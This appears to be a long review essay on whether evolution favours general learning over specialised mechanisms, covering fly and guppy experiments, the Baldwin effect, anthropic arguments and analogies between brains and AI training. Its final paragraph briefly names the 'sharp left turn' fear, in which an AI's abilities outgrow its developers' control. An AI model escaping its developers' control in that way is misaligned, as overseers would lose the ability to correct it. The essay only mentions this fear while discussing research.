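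The simulation shows that varied tasks can favour a general learning rule, but Chalmers had made specialised solutions harder to find. The simulated genome could encode a way of learning but no starting connections, so instinct was impossible. All the tasks were of one simple type. Chalmers warned that real genomes shape the brain's initial structure, which would change the conclusions about innateness.

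Tadeusz Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reviews selection experiments on fruit flies that he and Frederic Mery began in the early 2000s. In every generation, flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the two fruits contained quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. The researchers then offered both fruits without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not contained it before. They alternated which fruit contained quinine between generations, so no fixed preference could help for long.

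At first the flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations they learned well. The researchers then tried a different task, in which a smell warned of violent shaking. The selected flies were better at this too, although the punishment was different and they did not have to lay eggs. They also remembered the smell better a day later, though selection had required them to remember for only about six hours. Selection for one narrow task had therefore improved a more general ability.

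Selection can also make learning more specialised. In the second fly experiment in Dunlap's thesis, smells were reliable guides for some populations and colours for others. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the type of cue that had been reliable for their population. This resembles the rats' readiness to connect illness with taste. Dunlap's laboratory kept some evolved populations to study whether their learning carried over to other tasks, but Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition* says the laboratory lost them when the pandemic forced it to close.

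Evidence from natural populations is also inconclusive. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, compared two fly species that separated less than half a million years ago. One feeds on many fruits and the other almost entirely on a single toxic one. The specialist learned to avoid a taste that had been paired with quinine but, oddly, to approach a visual pattern that had been paired with quinine. The generalist showed no learning in either test, although another group had found that it could learn to associate smells with electric shocks. Learning in the two senses had not simply improved or declined together as the species diverged, but because the generalist failed both tests, the results cannot show much about how its learning abilities are related.

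### One mechanism with different settings

A single kind of learning could produce both results if evolution adjusts its settings. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) develops this idea with a model of memory. In the model, each time an animal notices something, its memory of that thing gains weight, which then decays. If the weight reaches a threshold, the memory becomes permanent.

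For example, suppose each sighting adds 1 unit to a memory, the memory loses 0.1 units a minute, and it becomes permanent at 4 units. If the animal sees something every five minutes, the memory gains a net 0.5 units per cycle and becomes permanent after about half an hour. If it sees something only once an hour, the memory fades within ten minutes of each sighting and never becomes permanent. These settings filter out coincidences, but they would be dangerous for an animal that had to remember a rare predator. Evolution could solve this by slowing the decay or by making frightening events add more units.

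The same settings control which combinations an animal learns. Lotem and Halpern call learning combinations "chunking", and it lets an animal treat "A then B" as different from A or B alone. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so an animal that remembered them all would run out of memory and generalise badly. With suitable memory decay, the animal retains only combinations that keep recurring. Lotem and Halpern suggest that different tuning of a similar process could even explain the gap between humans and other animals in sequence learning, which language depends on.

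This is a theory of how specialised abilities might evolve from shared parts, and its "nodes" do not correspond to identified neurons. It is close to Byrnes's view that cortical areas run one algorithm with different settings. It also makes general and specialised learning harder to distinguish. Even if rats' taste aversions come from the ordinary learning mechanism with a longer memory, a modular theorist could still call that version specialised, because selection tuned it for one problem.

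### What better learning costs

Flies can be bred to learn better in two dozen generations, so it is puzzling that they had not already evolved to do so. One reason, which Mery and Kawecki found in 2003, is that flies bred for learning survive less well than ordinary flies when food is scarce. They put ten eggs from a tested population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain and counted the survivors. With plenty of food, flies bred for learning did as well as ordinary ones. When food was scarce, Kawecki reports, ordinary flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while flies bred for learning made up about 55% in theirs.

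The larvae suffered this disadvantage before they had used their ability to learn about fruit. The researchers also crossed separately bred populations to check whether inbreeding was responsible, and the difference remained. Conversely, flies bred to survive on poor food became worse learners. The lifespans of females bred for learning were 15% shorter than those of ordinary females, although few wild flies live long enough for this to matter.

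In a 2013 study, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9%. Large-brained females did better on a task that involved telling numbers apart. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. This fits the idea that an animal has to save energy elsewhere to support more brain tissue.

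The disadvantages of learning quickly vary. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long and laid as many eggs as other wasps. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the populations gradually lost the ability once the researchers stopped selecting for it. Fast learners do not always do better in the wild, either. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release. Large-brained guppies, however, survived better than others when they lived with predators.

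Human brains use an especially large amount of energy. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and in infants the share can reach 50%. A larger brain must therefore have brought strong advantages for selection to favour it. The energy use does not show what those advantages were, because a large collection of specialised mechanisms would need energy too.

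### The Baldwin effect

Learning takes time and carries risks, so one might expect evolution to replace learned skills with innate ones. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that learning could help this happen, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that can nearly do something useful by instinct learn the rest quickly and leave more offspring, so genes that make more of the skill innate spread.

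Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the best-known demonstration in 1987. Their simulated organisms had 20 connections, each of which could be on or off. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations was useful, and an organism with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none. If instinct fixed every setting, natural selection would have almost no differences in success to act on, because only about one random organism in a million would have the right combination. Even if such an organism appeared, mating would break up its combination.

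Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some connections undecided. Each organism had 1,000 attempts to set its undecided connections by guessing, and stopped if it hit on the right combination. Its fitness was

F = 1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of attempts it had left. An organism that failed had a fitness of 1, and one that succeeded at once had a fitness of about 20. The table gives the average for organisms whose other connections are already correct.

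| Undecided connections | Possible settings | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Learning lets evolution approach the one successful combination of genes gradually, because organisms born with more of the correct genes can learn the rest sooner. In the first generation of the simulation, half the genes were left for learning to set, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed, so only about three in every 1,000 had any chance. These few had more offspring, and correct genes soon spread while wrong ones disappeared.

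However, the slope becomes nearly flat at the top, where genetically fixing the last five connections raises fitness by only 3%. Many genes in the simulation stayed undecided. Once learning is quick and dependable, selection for making a skill fully innate is weak.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, tested how learning affects the evolution of innate preferences in flies. They selected some populations for laying eggs on orange and others for laying on pineapple. Half of the populations could first learn to avoid the wrong fruit, which contained quinine. Learning slowed the evolution of an innate preference for orange but sped it up for pineapple.

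Kawecki suggests that the flies' initial preferences explain the results. They already laid about 57% of their eggs on orange. Learning allowed flies with a weak preference for orange to catch up with those that had a strong one, so it hid the genetic difference from selection. Pineapple initially received only 40% of the eggs. Flies that strongly preferred orange rarely tried pineapple and learned little, while those with a weaker preference learned more, so learning magnified the difference. Kawecki treats this as a hypothesis, but it shows why the Baldwin effect need not always occur.

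Le's (2026) simulation in *Relocating Nonlinearity* found that innate skill usually failed to catch up with performance after learning. Le evolved small computer programs and attached a separate learning algorithm to most of them. The program turned each input into a number, which the algorithm used to predict the right answer. The algorithm started afresh with every new program, so nothing it learned passed to the next generation. Le compared how well the program did on its own, which represents innate skill, with how well it did after learning.

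Innate skill caught up in only 4 of 63 combinations of problem and learner, and three of those four had no learner attached. The gap grew in 44. One problem was to decide whether four inputs contained an even or odd number of −1s. With one type of learner, accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100% over 100 generations, while innate accuracy fell from 71% to 39%. Le attributes this to the learner making it unnecessary for programs to predict the answer on their own. A program that added up the four inputs would predict the answer poorly by itself but would give this learner everything it needs.

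Le cites earlier work by Giles Mayley that describes two opposing effects of learning. Learning makes evolution easier, but it also hides genetic faults from selection by compensating for them. A skill becomes innate only if the disadvantages of learning it are large enough to outweigh this second effect. Learning had no such disadvantages in Le's simulation, which favours the second effect, and evolving programs are very unlike animals. Still, Midler and Pan Vazquez's networks showed a similar pattern, evolving to learn much faster without performing better at birth.

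The limited size of the genome also makes it harder for learned skills to become innate in species with large brains. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, genes could specify exactly the connections that learning adjusted, but the human genome is too small to specify every synapse in the brain. A learned skill can become innate only if a compact wiring rule would produce it. The cortex might therefore continue for millions of years to learn skills that would have been useful at birth. This weakens the argument that anything humans have always needed must by now be innate, but not the same argument about animals such as foals, for which every hour of incompetence is dangerous.

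### Whether evolution can select for general intelligence

Tooby and Cosmides hold that evolution builds mechanisms for recurring problems, which seems to rule out an adaptation for solving new ones. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) disagree in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. Like those who appeal to innate rewards, they argue that motives such as hunger set a goal without fixing how to reach it. A hungry child may cry, copy a sibling, or work out how to open a cupboard. Natural selection can therefore favour any mechanism that helps get food, however general.

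They think an unstable climate made such mechanisms valuable. During the past million years, Europe switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold steppe, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. In Stephens's model, this kind of change favours learning, because parents and children could face different conditions while one year still resembled the next. But other mammals lived through the same climate without becoming as intelligent as humans, so the climate can be only part of the explanation.

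Chiappe and MacDonald also point to comparisons between animals. In a 2002 study of primates, Simon Reader and Kevin Laland found that species with more neocortex and striatum relative to brainstem more often invented new behaviour, used tools and learned from one another. This ratio happens to compare regions that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch with one that he thinks does not. Birds with relatively large forebrains also more often find new ways to feed. Ravens can get meat hanging from a perch on a long string by pulling some of it up with the beak, holding the string with a foot and pulling again. The biologist Bernd Heinrich reported that some did this suddenly, without gradual trial and error.

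Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that selection cannot adapt a species to novelty, since a truly new problem has never affected its ancestors. But new problems share recurring structure with old ones. Causes come before effects, similar things tend to behave alike, and some events regularly go together. Koenigshofer thinks that evolution produced separate specialised mechanisms for such relations, and that general intelligence emerges from them.

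Koenigshofer is right that selection needs something to recur, but what recurs can be very abstract. In Chalmers's simulation, the same 20 tasks recurred in every generation, and the rule that evolved to handle them also worked on new ones. A mechanism that learns about causes would likewise apply to food, tools and other people. It would be both "specialised" in Koenigshofer's sense and general-purpose in the sense that matters for the cortex. The two sides differ on whether the mind has one such mechanism or several, but neither requires innate concepts such as "snake" or "cheater".

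### General ability in other animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, or *g*. If other animals show the same tendency, general intelligence may be much older than language and schooling. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that relied on different senses and motives. A single factor accounted for 38% of the differences between their scores.

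Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such studies in 2017. They concluded that the evidence for general intelligence was good in rodents and primates, and that it was hard to reconcile with a mind made entirely of independent modules. They also proposed that general ability evolved alongside learning from others, since a young animal with skilled role models benefits more from a capable brain.

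Critics doubt that the factor measures intelligence. A healthy, calm or hungry mouse may do better on every task that offers food, regardless of how well it learns. Burns and Saltz note that an animal that learns well in one situation may also gain resources that help it in others. The correlations may also be weaker than the famous studies suggest. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of only 0.185.

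Even a strong general factor would be indirect evidence about learning algorithms. It describes differences between individuals, and better nutrition, for example, could improve many separate mechanisms at once. Conversely, brain areas that share an algorithm could differ in their settings and inputs, so scores on different tasks might hardly correlate across animals.

### The human brain as a large primate brain

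The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped change how biologists compare brains by finding a quick way to count brain cells. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform soup, counts the nuclei in small samples, and uses a stain to tell neurons from other cells. In 2009 her group reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, somewhat fewer than the traditional estimate of 100 billion. About 16 billion are in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum.

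Among rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. Among primates, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, so a primate brain can hold far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain with that many would weigh around 35 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has 6 or 7 billion neurons, less than half the number in the human cortex.

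This fits well with the idea of a general learner. Byrnes expects a learning algorithm to work better when it has more capacity, and enlarging an existing cortex requires fewer new genetic instructions than building a set of new mechanisms. But a neuron count doesn't measure how neurons connect, so evolution could have rewired the human brain in important ways without changing the total.

Neuron counts alone do not explain ability either. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum. Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but a 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion in its neocortex, which is more than a human has. Lotem and Halpern argue that extra neurons are useful only if the animal's way of learning creates a demand for them. Humans may have much more to learn than whales because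 they have hands, a long childhood and relatives who talk to them.

### What toddlers do better than apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, we might expect even young children to beat apes at every task. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The tests covered physical skills, such as following a hidden reward, judging quantities or choosing a tool, and social skills, such as copying a solution or understanding where someone was pointing.

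| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social world | 74% | 33–36% for both apes | 33–36% for both apes |

The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for social learning, which later let them acquire everything else from their culture. On this view, children overtake apes in physical reasoning because other people teach them, so adult abilities are a poor guide to what humans inherit.

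The social tests favoured the children because a human ran them. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who pointed at things and talked to them, so their advantage might have been learned. Equal scores on the physical tests need not mean equal ability to learn, because many of the apes were older and had years more experience with objects. An advantage in social learning also does not require a large set of innate social concepts, because a stronger wish to watch and please other people would give a general learner much better information to learn from.

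### Skills that culture supplies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success depends less on individual intelligence than on knowledge that groups accumulate over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather nardoo but not to prepare it properly, and they grew weaker however much they ate. The traditional preparation largely removes an enzyme in raw nardoo that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, but the Yandruwandha took in a third explorer, John King, who survived.

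These men could not work out what was wrong with their food by using their general intelligence, and the Yandruwandha did not need to know about vitamins to avoid the problem. Skills that look like products of individual reasoning, or like specialised instincts for finding food, can therefore come from copying. Henrich thinks evolution has adapted humans to copy well, for example by making them inclined to copy successful and respected people.

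Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), where she argues that culture supplies some of the mechanisms people think with, as well as the knowledge they think about. Reading is her clearest case, because it is as fast and automatic as a module should be, yet people have to learn it from others. She thinks that imitation, language and the ability to understand what others are thinking develop in a similar way. In her account, genes contribute a small set of starting conditions, including an interest in faces and voices, a tolerant temperament, and more powerful versions of the general learning and memory that other animals have.

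Some evidence about understanding other minds comes from deaf people in Nicaragua, who developed a new sign language after schools for deaf children opened in the late 1970s. Its earliest users had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these signers, by then adults, often failed to predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, did better. Two years later, the older group had learned more signs for mental states and had improved at these predictions.

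If the ability simply matured with age, an adult who has lived among people for more than 20 years should not fail such a test. The result is harder to use against a mechanism that evolved to develop with the help of conversation, as vision develops with the help of light. Heyes's account also relies heavily on general learning, because people can acquire a skill from their culture only if their brains are able to learn it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have had many of the same lessons as children but do not learn to talk, so her account must assume that human and ape learning differ from the start, either in some large ways or in several small ones that add up.

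## How the assumption shapes arguments about whether evolution favours general intelligence

Whether human learning differs from ape learning in one large way or in many small ones also affects how likely human intelligence was to evolve. If the cortex runs one simple learning algorithm, little had to evolve. Once mammals had the algorithm, a lineage could become more intelligent by growing more cortex, and the remaining gains could come from culture. If human thought depends on hundreds of specialised mechanisms, all of them had to evolve and work together, which would have taken more steps and may have depended on luck.

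| | One simple general learner | Many specialised mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap between humans and chimpanzees** | Mostly more cortex and accumulated culture | New mechanisms, for language and cooperation among other things, which evolved within about 6 million years |
| **Other species** | Many have most of what they need, but lack the hands, the long childhood or the talkative relatives to make use of it | Each has the mechanisms that its own way of life favoured, and few are close to human ability |
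| **Role of the environment** | Supplies most of the mind's content, and many different environments would do | Had to present our ancestors with the right series of problems |

The table is based on the assumption that a simple algorithm is also easy for evolution to find, which need not be true. The one useful combination in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation was simple to write down, but natural selection could hardly have found it without the help of learning. A hundred mechanisms that each help a little could be easier to evolve than one simple algorithm that is useless until it is complete. To conclude that a simple learner would be easy to evolve, we therefore also need to show that a path of small improvements leads to it.

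### What our existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine an argument made by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by David Chalmers, who ran the simulation of evolving learning rules. Moravec and Chalmers reasoned that human intelligence is not especially hard to evolve, because evolution produced it. They concluded that engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build, and will probably build it before long.

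Shulman and Bostrom point out that the step from evolution to engineers depends on how good engineers are, which we cannot learn from evolution. They are mainly concerned with the step before it, and they use two scenarios to show why. In "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

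In both scenarios, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in worlds that produced them. Whether our existence still favours one scenario depends on how people should reason about being observers, which philosophers disagree about.

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the disagreement. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a separate numbered room. A woman who knows all this discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

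According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the people who actually exist. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. The probability of heads is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist. Before she knows her room number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she should end up considering heads and tails equally likely.

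SSA and SIA lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. If we use SSA and sample from "evolved intelligent beings", our existence favours neither scenario, because in both, every such being evolved somewhere. Under SIA, someone who starts out thinking the two scenarios equally likely should conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it contains so many more observers like us. Even if biologists had evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still think Non-hard Intelligence far more likely.

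Many people would see this as a reason to distrust SIA, because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Another strange result is that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. SIA also does not favour the scenarios in which intelligence evolves most easily. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and see no sign of aliens, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere.

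Neither assumption depends on how the brain works. To infer from human existence alone that intelligence evolved easily, and from that that the brain's learning algorithm is simple, one has to accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) or something like it. Those who don't accept such an assumption need evidence from the details of evolution.

### Clever animals and the timing of evolution

Some of that evidence comes from abilities that our existence did not require. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with intelligent life. Humans would exist without it, so finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. Intelligence in animals outside our line of descent provides similar evidence, even under SSA.

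Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, may reason about as well as the non-human great apes. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving fairly complex brains from simple nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

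These animals are weaker evidence about the other steps towards human-level intelligence. A crow may solve problems with an algorithm that would not produce human-level ability however large its brain became, much as a chess program cannot become a general thinker. The octopus and the crow also inherited neurons from an ancestor they share with us, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so that step could have been a fluke. The absence of another human-level species does not prove that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many species to extinction and already occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user.

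Neither octopuses nor birds have a six-layered neocortex, which matters for the dispute about the cortex. If they can still learn in a general way, then more than one kind of brain can support general learning, and evolution did not need to produce one particular circuit for it.

The timing of human evolution limits how many flukes our history is likely to contain. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to a group of people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. The people who succeed spend about the same time on each of the very hard locks. Even a lock that would normally take a million years takes them 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour, because anyone who took longer failed. The time left at the end is about as long as each hard lock took.

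The physicist Brandon Carter had developed the mathematics behind this in the 1980s. A "hard step" is one that would on average take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in order by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within their habitable period T, the share that do so by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. With 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and with 100, about two in ten billion. Hard steps would also tend to be far apart in time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

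This is good evidence against a long series of extreme flukes between apes and humans, but not against evolved modularity, because ordinary natural selection could have produced hundreds of mechanisms in that time, or earlier, without any of them being a hard step. The result is also compatible with at least one fluke. Carter thought intelligence was probably rare, because it would be a strange coincidence if its typical waiting time matched the lifetime of a star. But the fluke could have been the origin of life or of complex cells, neither of which has anything to do with how brains learn.

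The model also cannot detect dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few can develop into a human-level brain, and the first kind to appear prevents others from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare even though the few successful planets had ordinary histories. A cortex that works better as it gets larger could be this sort of luck.

### Easy and hard paths

A powerful general learner might still fail to become generally intelligent. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two hypotheses about the environments in which learners develop. On the "easy paths" hypothesis, general intelligence is a great advantage in many environments, and small improvements lead towards it. On the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most learners get stuck with narrow skills. This would sometimes happen even where general intelligence would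 do better, because no series of small improvements leads from those skills to general intelligence.

Ngo thought the history of AI supported hard paths. Researchers had expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, Go or the video game StarCraft well, but each time they built a machine that could do little else. People often reply that humans became intelligent without anyone designing their environment. Ngo answered that this reflects the same selection effect, since observers will always come from an environment that produced intelligence.

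He then lists features that may have helped our ancestors, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a voice capable of speech. If intelligence needed all of these at once, the right environment would be hard to reproduce. The list is only suggestive, because we do not know which features mattered.

To avoid relying on our own history, Ngo imagines giving another species as many neurons as humans have, without increasing its brain's weight or energy use. The animal's body stays the same, but its brain can evolve for about a hundred million years. He expects nearly any species would gain new narrow skills, but most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary to benefit from language, and others lack limbs that could use complex tools. Pilot whales, which by one estimate have more neurons in the neocortex than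 we do, fit his expectation, though their neurons add weight and use energy, and they have had less time to evolve.

The selection effect still partly applies to the thought experiment, because all the animals in it share ancestors with us and may therefore share whatever made our line lucky. One of Ngo's examples of such luck is the small capacity of DNA, which may have forced brains to find general solutions instead of narrow ones. Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support, since some of their compressed networks adapted better to new conditions. When a reader summarised Ngo's argument as "elephants didn't evolve intelligence", he replied that this fact alone shows very little, because if elephants had evolved it, they would be asking the same question about primates.

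Ngo argues that the cortex could run a simple, general algorithm in every mammal and human-level intelligence could still be rare, because only an unusual environment would lead the algorithm to produce it. Debate about the brain often treats whether the algorithm is general and how rare human-level intelligence is as a single question.

GPT-3, a language model released the same year, challenged the idea of hard paths because it learned a wide range of skills just by predicting text. Ngo accepted that it had some human-like concepts but doubted that it could reason, and thought training on language alone might reach a limit before it produced good reasoning. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in a newsletter, had already moved towards easy paths because GPT-3 was so general. Shah's view has held up better for machines. Developers still begin by training models to predict text, then use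 reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach them to write code and solve scientific problems. But human writing is an environment that no other species has had, so the success of these models does not show that paths were easy for animals.

### Whether evolution was aiming at anything like culture

Humans went from making simple stone tools to building computers in a small fraction of the time since they split from chimpanzees. On its face, this suggests that a small change to the brain can greatly increase ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that we can learn little about intelligence itself from the speed of the change, because natural selection had not been favouring the relevant skills. A chimpanzee's reproductive success hardly depends on its ability to design technology, do science or build up culture. There may therefore be simple changes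 that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but that natural selection did not favour.

Christiano adds that natural selection cannot look ahead to what will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, while the large benefits of culture go to groups. If he is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is wide mainly because evolution was slow to select for culture. This fits well with the assumption that the brain is a general learner, because a chimpanzee's cortex might then already be capable of much more than chimpanzees use it for.

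In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives a probability of 50% that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at building up culture. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on that essay, he counts changes as simple if moderate selection for an early form of culture could produce them in about 100,000 years, a small fraction of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. He then considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

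| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it would mean for learning in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% | A modest improvement in a general learner could suddenly make culture worthwhile |
| Culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Chimpanzees may already have most of the learning ability they would need |
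| Culture requires skills too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | Other abilities, and perhaps new mechanisms, had to evolve first |

The case for the 40% explanation comes from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) steps, counting the one at which it fails. At 90% accuracy that is 10 steps, and at 95% it is 20. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long every tradition lasts, giving people twice as long to improve on it. A small change in the brain would then produce a sudden gain in culture.

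Ngo has doubts about the explanation closest to Christiano's argument. Language faces obstacles, since a speaker gains nothing without a listener and a listener has to worry about lies, but many animals help one another despite similar obstacles. Helping probably began among relatives, and language could have started the same way. If an early form of culture would have been so valuable to chimpanzees, it is odd that selection among close relatives did not produce it. Ngo still gives this explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

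Nobody has tried this, and the probabilities are only guesses, as Ngo says. Still, they show that the speed of human progress reveals little about the brain, because all three explanations predict a sudden rise in human ability and only one suggests that evolution needed to add something complicated.

### A general mind made of many tools

Hanson questions the assumption that a mind made of specialised parts must be narrow. He starts with single-celled organisms, which can live in a variety of environments because they make many more enzymes than any one environment requires. Producing the extra enzymes uses a lot of resources, but having them makes the organisms easier for evolution to modify.

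A problem in circuit design shows why. The task is to arrange simple logic gates so that they connect four inputs to four outputs in some desired way. Four gates are enough for every such task, but a random search with only four tends to get stuck. With sixteen gates, a great many arrangements do the same job, so the search can change one gate after another without losing what already works, until it finds something better.

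Hanson suggests that the brain likewise contains a very large set of mental tools, each perhaps highly specialised, and simple ways of trying out combinations of them. Evolution searches for good combinations over many generations, individuals search as they learn, and cultures search as people copy what works. Humans may have begun advancing rapidly once they had collected enough tools, or refined them enough, to copy one another reliably.

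He thinks this explains why people use less of the brain as they become skilled at a task, and why they can often recover after an injury by finding another combination of tools. We would also expect both from a general learner, so they do not favour his view. However, his idea does show how human intelligence could be modular and complicated without having been improbable, because evolution can collect tools gradually if each one is useful by itself.

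Hanson's picture also leaves much for general learning to do. A child who learns to read must find a new combination of tools that no ancestor used for that purpose, and whatever conducts the search has to work for reading, driving and algebra alike. Hanson's picture differs from Byrnes's mainly in that the search draws on a stock of finished tools rather than a cortex whose outputs are useless until it has learned. The evidence on how similar the areas of the cortex are fits Byrnes's picture more easily, unless most of the tools lie outside the cortex or differ in ways that anatomists cannot see.

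### Training as evolution or as a lifetime

Comparisons between brains and AI also depend on which part of AI development is treated as the counterpart of evolution. People often compare training a network to natural selection, because training adjusts the network's connections over many steps and natural selection adjusted our genes over many generations. On this view, a developer who trains a network is repeating a process that took nature hundreds of millions of years.

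Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes a different analogy for the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In this analogy, the human genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the adult corresponds to the trained network. The engineers correspond to evolution.

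He supports this with the rule that letting a computer search for an algorithm works best when the algorithm is very complicated and quick to run. A program that recognises pictures, for example, must contain countless details about how things look but takes only a moment to test. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take a supercomputer weeks to test but rest on a few simple principles, such as that things close together in space or time tend to be related. People can work out such principles themselves, and they invented nearly every learning algorithm now in use.

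This part of the argument rests on the assumption that the brain's learning algorithm is simple enough for people to understand. If the cortex also depends on thousands of evolved priors, engineers could not write them all down, and a long automatic search would look more necessary. Byrnes's view of AI therefore depends partly on his view of the cortex. Language models also complicate the comparison, because their ability to learn from examples in their prompts came from training, not from an engineer's design. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 does something like this, but says it is not the lasting kind of learning that lets a person build new knowledge on old.

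Byrnes argues that a general learning algorithm could be simple even though technological civilisation took so long to appear. Such an algorithm can reach human-level intelligence but does not have to, because the outcome also depends on its size, rewards and surroundings. Early humans also faced a chicken-and-egg problem, since sharing ideas and listening to them each brought no benefit without the other.

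Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, gives culture an even larger role in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* The title refers to a fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its developers' control, as human abilities outgrew what genes alone could provide. Pope says that in most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies and only genes carry information forward, whereas human culture preserved some of what people learned.

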